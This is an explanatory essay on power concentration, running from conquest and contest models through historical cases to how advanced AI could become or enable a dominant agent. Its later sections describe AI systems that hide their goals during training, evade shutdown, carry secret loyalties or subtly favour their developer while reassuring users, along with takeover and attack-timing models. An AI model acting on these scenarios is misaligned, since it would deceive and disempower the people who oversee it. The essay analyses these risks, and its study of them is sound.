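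Diminishing returns cause a lead to shrink over time. Suppose two rivals always use the same fraction of their land to support fighters, and each year all the land is divided again according to the formula. If one side has x times as much land as the other this year, it will have x^m times as much next year. At m = 0.5, a lead of 9 to 1 shrinks to 3 to 1, then to about 1.7 to 1, and continues toward equality. At m = 2, a lead of 1.1 to 1 grows to 1.21, 1.46, 2.1 and 4.6, and after five years it is 21 to 1. At the boundary, m = 1, any lead stays the same. The condition on income is separate, since an equal division of poor land can leave everyone hungry.

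*Ruling the Roost* (2024) reports an experiment in which groups of six competed for prizes called chickens. With patronage, the top player in each group won almost half of the chickens on average, and the bottom player won 2 percent. Without patronage, the top player won 20 percent and the bottom player won 13 percent, and winning a chicken made a player less likely to win later ones. A small change in the rules determined whether leads grew or faded. Even with patronage, the inequality was less extreme than the theory behind the experiment predicted.

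*The Strategy of Conquest* models neighbouring kingdoms whose rulers all want as many resources as possible. In each round, a randomly chosen ruler can stay at peace or attack a neighbour with everything he has. The winner takes the loser's whole kingdom, including its borders, and can immediately attack another neighbour. The game ends when every remaining ruler chooses peace, or when only one is left.

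Suppose A, B and C hold 60, 25 and 15 fields, all border one another, and m = 2. If A attacks C and then B, its chance of winning both fights is 0.94 × 0.90, or about 85 percent. A would then hold 85 fields on average, against 60 in peace. Attacking B first lowers the chance to 83 percent, and waiting until B or C has absorbed the other lowers it to 69 percent. Dziubiński and colleagues prove that under this formula, whenever m is above 1, the richer side gains on average from a fight, attacking at once beats waiting, and the best order of attack, if every rival is within reach, is from poorest to richest.

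Their main theorem follows from this. If m is above 1 and three or more rulers remain, each attacks when his turn comes, and the fighting ends only when a single ruler controls every kingdom that the others can reach. Even poor rulers attack, because they know that someone will attack them sooner or later and that waiting only gives their enemies time to grow.

The last ruler need not be the one who started out richest. In the example, A starts with more than B and C combined, so the island is certain to end up under one ruler, but A's chance of being that ruler depends on who moves first. If A moves first, its chance is 85 percent. If B or C moves first, those two fight each other, and A then has to face the winner, who holds their combined 40 fields. Over all three cases, A's chance is about 74 percent at m = 2 and 88 percent at m = 4.

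When m is very high, the results resemble the voting example. With 51, 25 and 24 fields, A wins almost every time. With 49, 26 and 25, B can conquer C and then outweigh A by 51 to 49. A becomes sole ruler only if it moves first, which happens a third of the time. B wins the other two thirds, because even when C moves first, its best hope is to attack B, and its likely defeat gives B the land it needs to beat A.

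Dziubiński and colleagues call a ruler strong if he has some order of attack in which he is richer than each opponent when they fight. A ruler surrounded by richer neighbours has no such order. In their calculations for ten kingdoms at m = 8, weak rulers could expect to end up with almost nothing. Removing borders between the kingdoms raised the number of weak rulers from two to three and then to four.

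Below m = 1, the poorer side gains from a fight on average, but it gains more by waiting for the others to fight first. Peace can then last if each ruler fears that a single war would set off a series of wars that only one ruler would survive. In calculations on thousands of randomly generated sets of ten kingdoms, Dziubiński and colleagues found peace more often when resources were more equal. If one kingdom is rich enough, peace is impossible because all the others want to conquer it. In a bargaining experiment, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015, *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*) found that conflict was more likely between unequal sides when players made their own demands, but the imbalance made no difference when they were responding to a mediator's proposal.

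Even a low m may not save the weaker kingdoms. Dziubiński and colleagues also study a version of the model in which the winner of a battle takes only one territory. They show that if only two rulers remain, or if every territory borders every other, the game still ends with a single ruler whatever the value of m. Hirshleifer's rivals can coexist when m is below 1 because his formula divides the land, so the weaker side always keeps some. But in the conquest game the outcome of each battle is uncertain, and a ruler who loses enough battles is eliminated.

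The result depends on rulers valuing the hundredth field as much as the first and accepting any gamble that gains them fields on average. If A could use only 60 fields, A would gain nothing from conquest and would face a 15 percent chance of losing everything. The result also assumes that rulers can't form alliances and that a defender has no advantage over an attacker with the same resources. The assumption that a ruler can attack several rivals before any responds seems to matter less. When Dziubiński and colleagues let rulers make only one attack per turn, all their randomly generated cases with m between 2 and 32 still ended with one ruler.

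Dziubiński and colleagues illustrate their model with Qin, one of the Warring States of ancient China. Qin's rulers carried out reforms that greatly increased its resources, and between 230 and 221 BC its armies conquered the other six major states, starting with Han, the weakest. This sequence fits the model well. But all their examples, which also include Rome, Persia and the early Arab empire, are states that succeeded, so they give little evidence of how often a state with a similar lead failed to build an empire.

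### The Spanish conquests in the Americas

The Spaniards conquered Mexico and Peru with far fewer resources than their opponents. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers and 16 horses, and Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532. Their opponents could raise armies of tens of thousands. Historians usually explain the outcome by technology, disease and local allies, and the order of events helps to separate the effects of each.

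Steel weapons, armour, guns and horses let small groups of Spaniards survive battles in which they were heavily outnumbered. Cortés's men held out against the armies of Tlaxcala, an independent state at war with the Aztecs, before Tlaxcala's leaders decided to join them. At Cajamarca, Pizarro's men killed thousands of Atahualpa's largely unarmed attendants without losing a man. But Cortés had the same equipment in June 1520, when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of Spaniards. Pizarro's surprise attack also depended on Atahualpa agreeing to meet him.

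Smallpox came to central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had made his alliance with Tlaxcala and entered the capital. Disease therefore can't explain either event, but it helps explain the city's fall a year later. The epidemic killed many of the city's people, including Cuitláhuac, the ruler who had expelled the Spaniards. It also killed many of Cortés's allies. In Peru, an epidemic probably arrived before Pizarro and killed the emperor Huayna Capac. His sons Atahualpa and Huáscar then fought a civil war over the succession.

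Local allies supplied most of the soldiers. After the defeat of 1520, the surviving Spaniards recovered in Tlaxcala. When Cortés returned to besiege Tenochtitlan in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous troops. Small warships built by his men helped cut the city off from the surrounding lake. In Peru, former supporters of Huáscar and peoples the Incas had conquered fought on Pizarro's side.

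Spanish failures elsewhere suggest that technology alone was not enough. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, where they found no comparable allies and no empire to take over. Only four survivors of the expedition reached Mexico. In southern Chile, the Mapuche had no central ruler for the Spaniards to capture, and they learned to fight on horseback. After they killed the Spanish governor in 1598, the Spaniards had to abandon their towns south of the Biobío river. The places differed in many ways, so these cases are not conclusive, but they suggest that allies and existing empires made a large difference.

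Cortés was therefore not a dominant agent when he arrived. He became the leader of a coalition that was stronger than the Aztecs, and its members wanted different things. The Tlaxcalans wanted to defeat an old enemy, and few of them can have wanted the three centuries of Spanish rule that followed. Disease did more to prolong that rule than to establish it, because the populations that might have overthrown it shrank enormously in the century after the conquest. A contest formula could describe the final siege reasonably well if the allied troops were counted on Cortés's side, but it couldn't have predicted in 1519 which side they would join.

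### The United States after 1991

Political scientists disagreed about how long American unipolarity would last. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that it could last for decades, because no leading state in modern history had been so far ahead in economic, military and technological power at the same time. Opposing the United States would be so expensive that other states would rather get along with it. He thought geography helped too, since oceans separate the United States from its potential rivals, while China, Russia, Japan and Germany are all close to other major powers. If one of them armed itself heavily enough to challenge the United States, it would alarm its neighbours first.

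Balancing theory predicts that states will build up their own forces or form alliances against the strongest power. With no world government to protect them, they have reason to fear any concentration of power. Kenneth Waltz, the theory's best-known defender, expected states to balance against the United States too. In *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), Christopher Layne predicted that new great powers would end the unipolar period between 2000 and 2010.

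In the 1990s and 2000s, the evidence mostly favoured Wohlforth. No group of major powers formed a military alliance against the United States, and many of Russia's former allies joined NATO, the American-led alliance. France, Germany and Russia opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq only through diplomacy, and they didn't prevent it. China has since narrowed the gap in wealth and military strength considerably. Defenders of balancing theory can point to China's armed forces as the response they predicted. But China's economy would probably have grown quickly whatever it thought of American power, so its rise is weaker evidence for the theory than a deliberate counter-alliance would have been.

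The two theories can both be right at different sizes of lead. Balancing is worthwhile when a coalition has a realistic chance of matching the leader, as the voters with 26 and 25 votes do, but pointless when the coalition would have 49 votes against 51. Wohlforth believed that the United States' lead was too large for a coalition to match. He could be right about the 1990s and less right about later decades, because rivals can grow until a coalition could match the leader, even if the leader loses no power in absolute terms. Even then, the coalition might not hold together, which can protect the leader.

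The American lead produced more influence in some places than in others. In 1991 an American-led coalition expelled Iraq's army from Kuwait after six weeks of bombing and about 100 hours of ground fighting. In Afghanistan, American and allied forces drove the Taliban from power in 2001 and then fought them for twenty years, but the Taliban retook the country in 2021.

Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), written after the American defeat in Vietnam, explains such defeats by what each side has at stake. The weaker side is often fighting for its survival, while the stronger side's politicians and voters will accept only limited losses because their own survival isn't at risk. In Vietnam, the communist forces lost many times more people than the Americans, who lost about 58,000, but kept fighting until the Americans left.

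The contest formula can represent this because F stands for effort, not resources. A state with 50 times its enemy's resources has no advantage if it commits 2 percent of them and the enemy commits everything. Mack's weaker side fights hard because it values the prize more, which differs slightly from Hirshleifer's paradox of power, where the poorer side fights hard for a prize that both sides value equally.

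Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) examined wars between very unequal sides from 1800 to 1998. The stronger side won about 71 percent of them overall, but only 45 percent of those after 1950. He explained the outcomes more by strategy than by what each side had at stake, and found that the weaker side did best when it fought in a way the stronger side wasn't prepared for, such as answering a conventional invasion with guerrilla warfare.

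These figures probably make strong states look weaker than they are. A weak state that expects to lose usually gives in without a war, and a count of wars leaves out those cases. A strong state that withdraws may also be getting what it wants most. The United States could have used far more of its power in Vietnam, including nuclear weapons, but its leaders cared more about avoiding a wider war and about what voters at home would accept. Of the six conditions, use failed more clearly than override did. Many weaker parties can survive beside a much stronger one in this way, each keeping what it cares about most, as long as the stronger party has other uses for the effort needed to defeat them.

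## How advanced AI could create such a gap

No country or company today could prevail against the rest of the world combined. According to *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent. Writers who think AI could change this describe three main routes. With AI's help, a country or company could outgrow everyone else. A small group could use AI to replace the soldiers, officials and workers it now depends on. Or an AI system could itself become the dominant agent.

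### Growth that speeds up with size

If two parties' resources grow exponentially at the same rate, and one starts with 2 units while the other starts with 1, the richer party will always have twice as much. The ratio changes if growth speeds up with size. Suppose each party's resources x grow at the rate

dx/dt = x²,

so that a party with twice the resources grows four times as fast. The solution is x(t) = 1/(1/x₀ − t), where x₀ is the starting amount.

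| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 0.49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The leader does nothing to hold the follower back, and both are on the same curve. The follower reaches 2 units, where the leader began, at t = 0.5, so it is always half a unit of time behind. The ratio of the leader's resources to the follower's grows because resources multiply by a larger factor in each half unit of time than in the one before.

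Under the equation, the leader's resources become infinite at t = 0.5, which is impossible, so growth has to slow down before then. If nobody can have more than 100 units, the leader reaches that limit at t = 0.49 and the follower at t = 0.99, and from then on they are equal. Accelerating growth can therefore give the leader an enormous but temporary lead, unless the leader uses it to stop the follower from catching up.

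William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar point about whole economies in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In their example, an economy has size e^(t²) at time t, and the leader stays one unit of time ahead, so its economy has size e^((t+1)²). The leader's economy is therefore e^(2t+1) times as large as the other, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2.

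MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth to accelerate because AI could do research. They estimate that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Developers have increased the computing power used in their largest training runs about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, total research effort would start to grow roughly as fast as AI's cognitive labour. They think a century's worth of technological progress could then happen in less than ten years.

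Faster growth also magnifies differences between growth rates. The American economy grew by about 3 percent a year between 1950 and 2020. If it had grown by 1.5 percent a year, it would have been a little over a third of its actual size in 2020. If both rates were ten times as high, the same gap would open in a little over eight years.

Whether AI research would accelerate itself depends on how much progress extra research effort produces. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. Suppose AI systems do all the research. More efficient software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research effort. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1. When r is below 1, the ratio between the leader's efficiency and a follower's also shrinks.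 For example, if each party's efficiency x grows at the rate dx/dt = √x, parties that start at 2 and 1 reach about 41 and 36 by t = 10. The gap grows from 1 to about 5, but the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.14.

The trends above are consistent with either case. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year while research effort doubles, r is about 1.6. But if the effort that matters is computing power for experiments, and that has grown 4.5-fold a year, as it has for the largest training runs, r is only about 0.7. AI systems could multiply the number of researchers quickly, but new chip factories and power stations take years to build. Much of the disagreement about runaway progress is therefore about how far a larger or better research workforce can make up for a shortage of experiments.

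*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first developer of sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the proponents quoted in the paper, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if progress becomes fast enough. The paper contrasts this doctrine with a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work without letting one party prevail over all the others.

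According to the dominance doctrine, once AI automates its own research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. The absolute gap does grow, even in the √x example. But in the contest formula, a side's chance of winning depends on the ratio between the two efforts, which grows only if r is above 1.

A leader might not need to fight. Hadshar discusses the possibility of "outgrowing the world", in which one country or company becomes much richer than everyone else combined. Suppose a company has 1 percent of the world's income, and its income grows by 30 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 3 percent. It would reach half of the total in about 20 years and 99 percent in about 40. If its income doubled every year, those times would fall to about 7 and 14 years. The company would have to stay ahead in AI throughout, even though its customers and suppliers would also gain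 from trading with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leader could improve its chances by claiming resources before others see their value, for example by buying rare minerals or building solar farms on the high seas or in space.

### Replacing the people a ruler depends on

Even dictators need other people to run the state and put down revolts, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership, who held most of the country's top security posts, tried to seize power and planned an assault on the Russian parliament building. Officers of the elite unit that was supposed to lead the assault balked, and the coup collapsed within three days.

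Large projects also need many workers. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million people to operate. A leader who could use AI systems instead would have to persuade, pay or keep secrets from far fewer people.

The more people a plot needs, the harder it is to keep secret. Suppose each participant has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others. A plot with 10 participants would stay secret about 90 percent of the time, one with 100 participants about 37 percent of the time, and one with 1,000 participants almost never. If AI systems that never exposed the plot did the work of 990 of those 1,000 people, the chance of secrecy would rise to about 90 percent.

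This assumes that the AI systems would cooperate. Thousands of soldiers each decide whether to obey an order, but thousands of copies of one AI model are likely to respond in the same way, and that response would depend largely on how a few people trained the model. If they trained it to refuse illegal orders, nearly every copy may refuse, and the plot fails. If they trained it to obey the head of state, there may not be even a minority that refuses.

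Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Hadshar's profile describes three ways someone could gain control of enough military AI to seize a country. A government might openly build systems that obey a particular official rather than the law. A developer might make them secretly loyal to itself, which less advanced AI could struggle to detect. Or an attacker with a large advantage in hacking might take over someone else's systems. The force could be small. Hadshar points out that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

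Automation could also weaken ordinary citizens' influence over their government. Workers can halt an economy by striking, and a government that depends on their taxes has reason to keep them healthy and productive. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the work, a strike would achieve little. Hadshar describes a hypothetical scenario, without a coup, in which a council directs American AI development and relies on one company's AI systems for forecasts, draft proposals and security. The systems subtly favour the company in each decision. People who ask their own AI advisers about this get reassuring answers, because those advisers run on the same companies' models.

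Such takeovers could fail for several reasons. Armies may be slow to hand weapons to systems they can't test thoroughly, though fear of a rival could hurry them. Developers can train AI to obey the law, and outside auditors can check it for hidden loyalties. Most people who are powerful now would lose from someone else's takeover, so they have reason to resist one if they can see it coming. A plotter who relies on AI also takes a personal risk, because without human soldiers to fall back on, he can't easily stop AI systems that turn out to pursue other goals.

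A successful coup would make someone dominant within one country. That country might still have rivals as strong as before, so the wider world could remain multipolar. But you could infer much more about the country from its ruler's preferences than when the ruler needed the support of generals, officials and voters.

### An AI system as the dominant agent

If a ruler replaces people with AI systems, those systems might become able to take the ruler's place too. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that AI systems might behave well during training and early use, then pursue their own goals once they had copied themselves widely and disabled the systems meant to shut them down. In Gans's version of the jungle, an AI that started with nothing had to acquire power one step at a time. In practice, people might hand over much of that power in advance by putting AI in charge of weapons, factories and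 computer networks.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress that intelligence alone would not be enough, and they deny that every capable AI must seek power. For an AI acting on its own, they consider capability along with autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence, strategic competence and the weakness of human safeguards. A brilliant system that can only answer questions in a sealed laboratory lacks most of these, while a less capable one that controls a power grid might have several.

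It also matters how many such systems there are. In a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the first AI able to disable its rivals would do so before they could protect themselves. They consider only AIs that seek power strategically, and their basic model contains four lengths of time:

- takeoff time (TT), from an AI's creation until it is free to act and able to plan an attack or a defence;
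- attack time (AT), from the end of takeoff until it can launch an attack that permanently disables an undefended rival;
- defence time (DT), from the end of takeoff until it has a working defence;
- lag time (LT), the delay between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.

The leader can attack at TT + AT, and the follower has a defence at LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so the leader wins if

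AT < LT + DT.

Suppose the leader needs 20 days to prepare an attack and the follower needs 10 to prepare a defence, but the follower is 15 days behind. The follower loses, because its defence will be ready 5 days too late. To survive, a follower has to prepare its defence faster than the leader prepares its attack, by a margin larger than the lag.

Nobody knows what these times would be, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign probabilities to their possible values. If the lag averages 60 days, say, attack time averages 6 and defence time averages 3, with a little uncertainty about each, a single winner is almost certain. If the averages are instead 15, 30 and 3, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3 percent. The model can therefore produce nearly any result, depending on the inputs.

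The case that attacking would be quicker than defending is provisional and rests mainly on computer security. If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, they will find the same flaw only 1 percent of the time, so a patch rarely stops the attack. A defender who finds and fixes all 100 flaws is safe. Attackers therefore have the advantage when both sides put in little effort, but defenders may have it when both put in a lot. An AI that could easily search an entire program might help the defender more than the attacker, provided the defender had time to run the search.

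Bostrom thought the shape of takeoff would matter too. In his example, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where its own work drives most of its improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would therefore reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival's AI began driving most of its own improvement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simple model doesn't capture this effect, because it includes only whether a defence exists in time, not how advanced the attacker has become.

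The growth table helps explain the disagreement. The follower's lag stays at half a unit of time while the ratio between leader and follower rises from 2 to 51. Only the lag matters if a completed defence protects against any attacker. But if a much more capable attacker can break through it, the ratio matters too, and accelerating growth helps the leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the shape of takeoff would matter again under a contest success function, which makes the result depend on relative strength.

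Even a leader who could win might choose not to attack. In a second version of the model, the leader compares the value of victory (V), of a failed attack (F) and of leaving the rival alone (N). With a chance p of success, it attacks if

pV + (1 − p)F > N, or p > (N − F)/(V − F).

If victory is worth 100 to the leader, peace 60 and failure 20, the leader attacks when it thinks its chance of winning is above 50 percent. If retaliation lowers failure to −60, the chance must be above 75 percent. If failure is no worse than peace, any chance of winning is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that a leader would nearly always attack unless failure carried a substantial penalty.

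An AI has less reason to attack if it doesn't know whether it is first, or if it has many rivals. An AI that doesn't know whether it is first might itself be about to be attacked, and preparing a defence would protect it. An attacker also has to defeat every rival to become the only power left. If it has a 90 percent chance against each, independently, it beats five rivals 59 percent of the time and ten rivals 35 percent of the time. In *The Strategy of Conquest*, additional rivals don't discourage attack when conflict is decisive, because each victory makes the winner richer and no ruler can build a lasting defence. Here, a completed defence stops every later attack, so even a weak AI can make itself safe if it has enough time.

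The model fits conflicts between AIs better than a conflict between an AI and humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that humans have no takeoff or lag time in the model's sense, and that disempowering them would probably look more like a conventional war than a single cyberattack. An AI might therefore disable every rival AI and still face billions of people who control most of the world's land, factories and weapons.

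### The case against a single winner

All these routes to a single winner are harder if leads are short and progress is slow. If capability doubles every d months, a lead of L months makes the leader 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower. With a three-month lead, the ratio is only 1.4 if doubling takes six months, but 8 if it takes one month and about 8,000 if it takes one week. An agent seeking dominance therefore needs its capability to double many times before a rival catches up.

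Hardware makes very short doubling times difficult. If training a new model takes three to six months, a developer with a three-month lead can complete at most one training run before its rival starts to benefit from similar advances. More chips and electricity would help, but suppliers need months or years to deliver them. Returns to intelligence itself may also diminish. Developers have had to multiply computing power for each roughly equal reduction in their models' prediction errors, although a small reduction can still make a model much more useful.

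These limits might not hold if AI began to improve in a different way. A system that could learn continuously, or rewrite the software around it without a new training run, might improve within days. The argument for slow progress also relies on conditions in today's companies, and an AI that had taken over the research might organise it very differently.

A leader must also turn its capability into power before others catch up. A cyberattack on rival developers might take days, but winning elections, buying up the world's chips or building an army would probably take years. Meanwhile, the defenders would have AI nearly as good as the leader's.

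Weaker parties can also combine. Suppose a leader with 2 units faces five followers with 1 unit each, and all of them grow according to dx/dt = x². The followers together have more than the leader only until t = 0.375, so an alliance formed after that would be too weak. But if the followers pooled their resources at the start and grew as a single party of 5 units, they would have 10 units by t = 0.1, when the leader would have only 2.5. A coalition that shares its research can therefore achieve much more than one that only promises to fight together, though its members would have to trust each other with their most valuable technology.

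Competition between AI developers has so far produced short leads. In 2023, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, told potential investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles, according to a document that Amadori and colleagues quote. Those models now exist and developers are still overtaking one another, but the prediction could yet come true because it concerned later cycles. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best models anyone could download and run were about three months behind the best models overall.

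MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that combined progress in computing power, algorithms and later refinements has been equivalent to increasing training computation more than 30-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a three-month lead has a little over twice the effective computation of its nearest follower. That advantage is useful in business but far smaller than the ratios in the dominance scenarios.

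However, short leads in the past are weak evidence about what happens once AI does most AI research. The dominance doctrine predicts that leads will grow after that point, so it is compatible with close competition before then. Public comparisons can also miss a lead because, as Hadshar notes, companies already use some models internally without releasing them. Measuring how much faster research goes when AI does more of it would provide better evidence. A company could have AI write most of its code and still progress at the old pace if its researchers were waiting for experiments to finish.

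### From a lead in capability to power

A developer with the most capable model may still have little power over other people. Its data centres stand on some government's territory, and that government can tax the developer, regulate it or send in the police. The developer buys its chips from other companies, which could sell to its rivals instead. It also sells much of its capability to customers, including governments and competitors, who can then use it against the developer's wishes. The developer may also have imperfect control of its model, in which case not all of the model's abilities add to the developer's power.

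Military advantage also needs more than knowledge. Amadori and colleagues report that supporters of the dominance doctrine expect technologies such as drone swarms, new weapons of mass destruction and defences that could stop a nuclear attack. An AI might design a missile defence in a week, but someone would still have to build thousands of interceptors and be confident that they worked. Until then, a rival with nuclear weapons could threaten retaliation. Cyberweapons need much less manufacturing, so a lead in developing them might become a lead in power sooner.

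A ruler could become dominant at home without having the best AI in the world. His AI would only have to do the jobs of soldiers and officials well enough for him to do without them. Close competition between developers might make this easier, because if one refused to build an army loyal to him personally, he could try another. Even if ten countries had equally capable AI, each could still have one person in control.

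## What the dominant agent wants, and why unrelated goals can collide

If a dominant agent emerges by one of these routes, how much changes for everyone else depends on whether what it wants involves things that other people need or use.

In a crowded world, even unrelated goals are likely to overlap somewhat. Suppose B and C use 80 of the island's 100 fields, and A wants the 10 with the best sunsets. If good sunsets have nothing to do with good farming, the chance that all 10 are vacant is about one in 94 million. But A would take only about eight of the 80 fields in use, so B and C could carry on much as before. If any 10 fields would do, A could use vacant ones and take nothing from anyone. How much an agent takes from others depends on how much it wants and how particular it is.

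### Hostile, indifferent, bounded and benevolent preferences

A hostile agent wants others to do badly. If A hates C, A might spend a day burning C's harvest even though A gets no grain from it. Hostile preferences always meet the reach condition, because they are about other people.

An agent that is indifferent to others may still harm them. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined an AI that would turn the whole planet into computing equipment to improve its chances of proving a mathematical conjecture. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that such an AI would bear people no ill will and might correctly predict that they would object. It would take their resources because leaving them any would make the proof less likely. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of this idea, that "you are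 made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

Designers can accidentally make an AI indifferent to something people care about. In a smaller example of Turner's, an AI crossing a room kicks a credit card under a fridge because nobody thought to penalise it for doing so.

A bounded agent wants only a limited amount of something, or wants it only for a limited time. Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or develop new technology, since that would keep you waiting. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that someone who cares most about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to improve their play.

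An agent with a bounded goal can have any attitude to other people. The milk-fetching AI might knock down a pedestrian if that saved it a second, because its goal limits how much it takes but not what it does to someone in the way.

A benevolent agent wants others to do well. If A wants everyone on the island to be well fed, A's preferences concern B and C as much as a hostile agent's would. B and C may still object, for example if A makes them grow cabbages when they would rather grow tobacco. But if A most wants B and C to decide for themselves, you can predict very little about what they will plant from what A wants.

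Most real agents have a mixture of these preferences, and an agent that cares about people may still override their wishes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes two ways this could happen with AI. The AI might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or it might value another goal so highly that enough progress toward it would outweigh that harm.

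### Red things and cube-shaped things

Grace gives an example of two people whose goals seem compatible. One wants all things to be red and the other wants all things to be cubes, so both would be satisfied if all things were red cubes. But if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two people are probably at odds.

Suppose there are 60 stones, and it takes one unit of energy to paint a stone red and one to cut it into a cube. With 120 units, every stone can become a red cube. With only 100, a dominant painter uses 60 and leaves 40, so 20 stones stay uncut, even though the painter would be happy to see more cubes. If the painter wants everything in the universe to be red, there may never be any energy left for cutting.

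Even with unlimited energy, one project can damage another. Cutting a painted stone chips off the paint, so the painter would want the cutter to finish first, and might stop anyone from cutting later.

Grace's example works best for agents that consistently maximise something, because they have a reason to use anything that could help. She doubts that all useful AI systems would be like that. A household robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of simple rules, such as which way to move in the hallway. It would reliably make the house tidier without looking for a new source of energy. She also notes that one agent can have more control without another having less.

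### A formal measure of power

To study these conflicts in general, researchers need a measure of how useful a position is to an agent whose goals they don't know. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proposed one called POWER, an agent's average ability to achieve many possible goals from a given state.

They represent a goal by a reward function R, which gives each state of the world a number. An agent with that goal moves from state to state to collect as much reward as it can. A reward t steps in the future counts only γ^t as much as one now, where γ is between 0 and 1, so a higher γ means a more far-sighted agent. Let V_R(s, γ) be the total reward that the best possible plan collects from state s. Then

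POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over goals R drawn from a probability distribution D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and can't affect that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total of the later rewards into an average per step. If all rewards are between 0 and 1, POWER is between 0 and 1 too.

Suppose an agent can move in one step to any of n states and stay there. Its POWER is the highest reward among those n states, averaged over the reward distribution. The table gives POWER for three reward distributions over 100 states. In the first, each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In the second, one random state is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. In the third, one random state is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1.

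| States the agent can choose from | Random rewards | One good state | One bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

More options never reduce POWER here, but how much they add depends on the goals. An agent that is hard to please, with only one good state, gains as much from the hundredth option as from the second, while one that is easy to please gains nothing after the second.

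Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution of goals. If the only goal in the distribution is to be shut down, the shut-down state has the highest POWER. They therefore look at what happens when the same rewards are reassigned to different states. Suppose a left-hand door leads to one room and a right-hand door leads to two, and a far-sighted agent must stay in whichever room it picks. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the rooms, and in four of them the best room is on the right. They prove general versions of this result. Shutdown is like the single room, so in many environments, the best plan for most reward functions avoids it.

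POWER treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment, so on its own it can't show how one agent's options affect another's.

### Two agents on a 3×3 grid

In 2022, Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI, with support from Simon Suo, extended POWER to a pair of simulated agents. One represents a human and the other a powerful AI that learns much faster. Their first experiment used a grid of nine cells. The agents can share a cell, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states, and they can pass through each other.

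The experiment has three steps:

1. The human learns the best way to act for each of many reward functions, while the AI moves at random. At this stage the AI is just part of the scenery.
2. The experimenters freeze what the human has learned. For each pair of human and AI reward functions, the AI then learns its own best way to act against that frozen human.
3. They calculate both agents' POWER in each of the 81 joint states, averaging over the pairs of reward functions, and measure how the two are correlated.

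The human's POWER here reflects how well the human does with habits that were learned before the AI became capable and are no longer the best. This differs slightly from the original measure.

When the two agents always had identical rewards, their POWER was also identical (a correlation of 1), because both agents collected the same reward at the same moment. The human was better off when the AI had more options. The human's POWER was slightly higher with the AI in the centre and the human in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914). The AI could make better use of the central position than the human could, and used it for the human's benefit.

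When the agents' rewards were unrelated, the correlation was about −0.5, meaning that states that gave the AI more POWER tended to give the human less. The human now did best in the centre with the AI in a corner. The human's position hardly affected the AI, apparently because the AI could exploit the human's fixed habits from anywhere. The AI's options were bad for the human, but the AI gained almost nothing from limiting the human's options, and in this respect it resembles an indifferent agent more than a hostile one.

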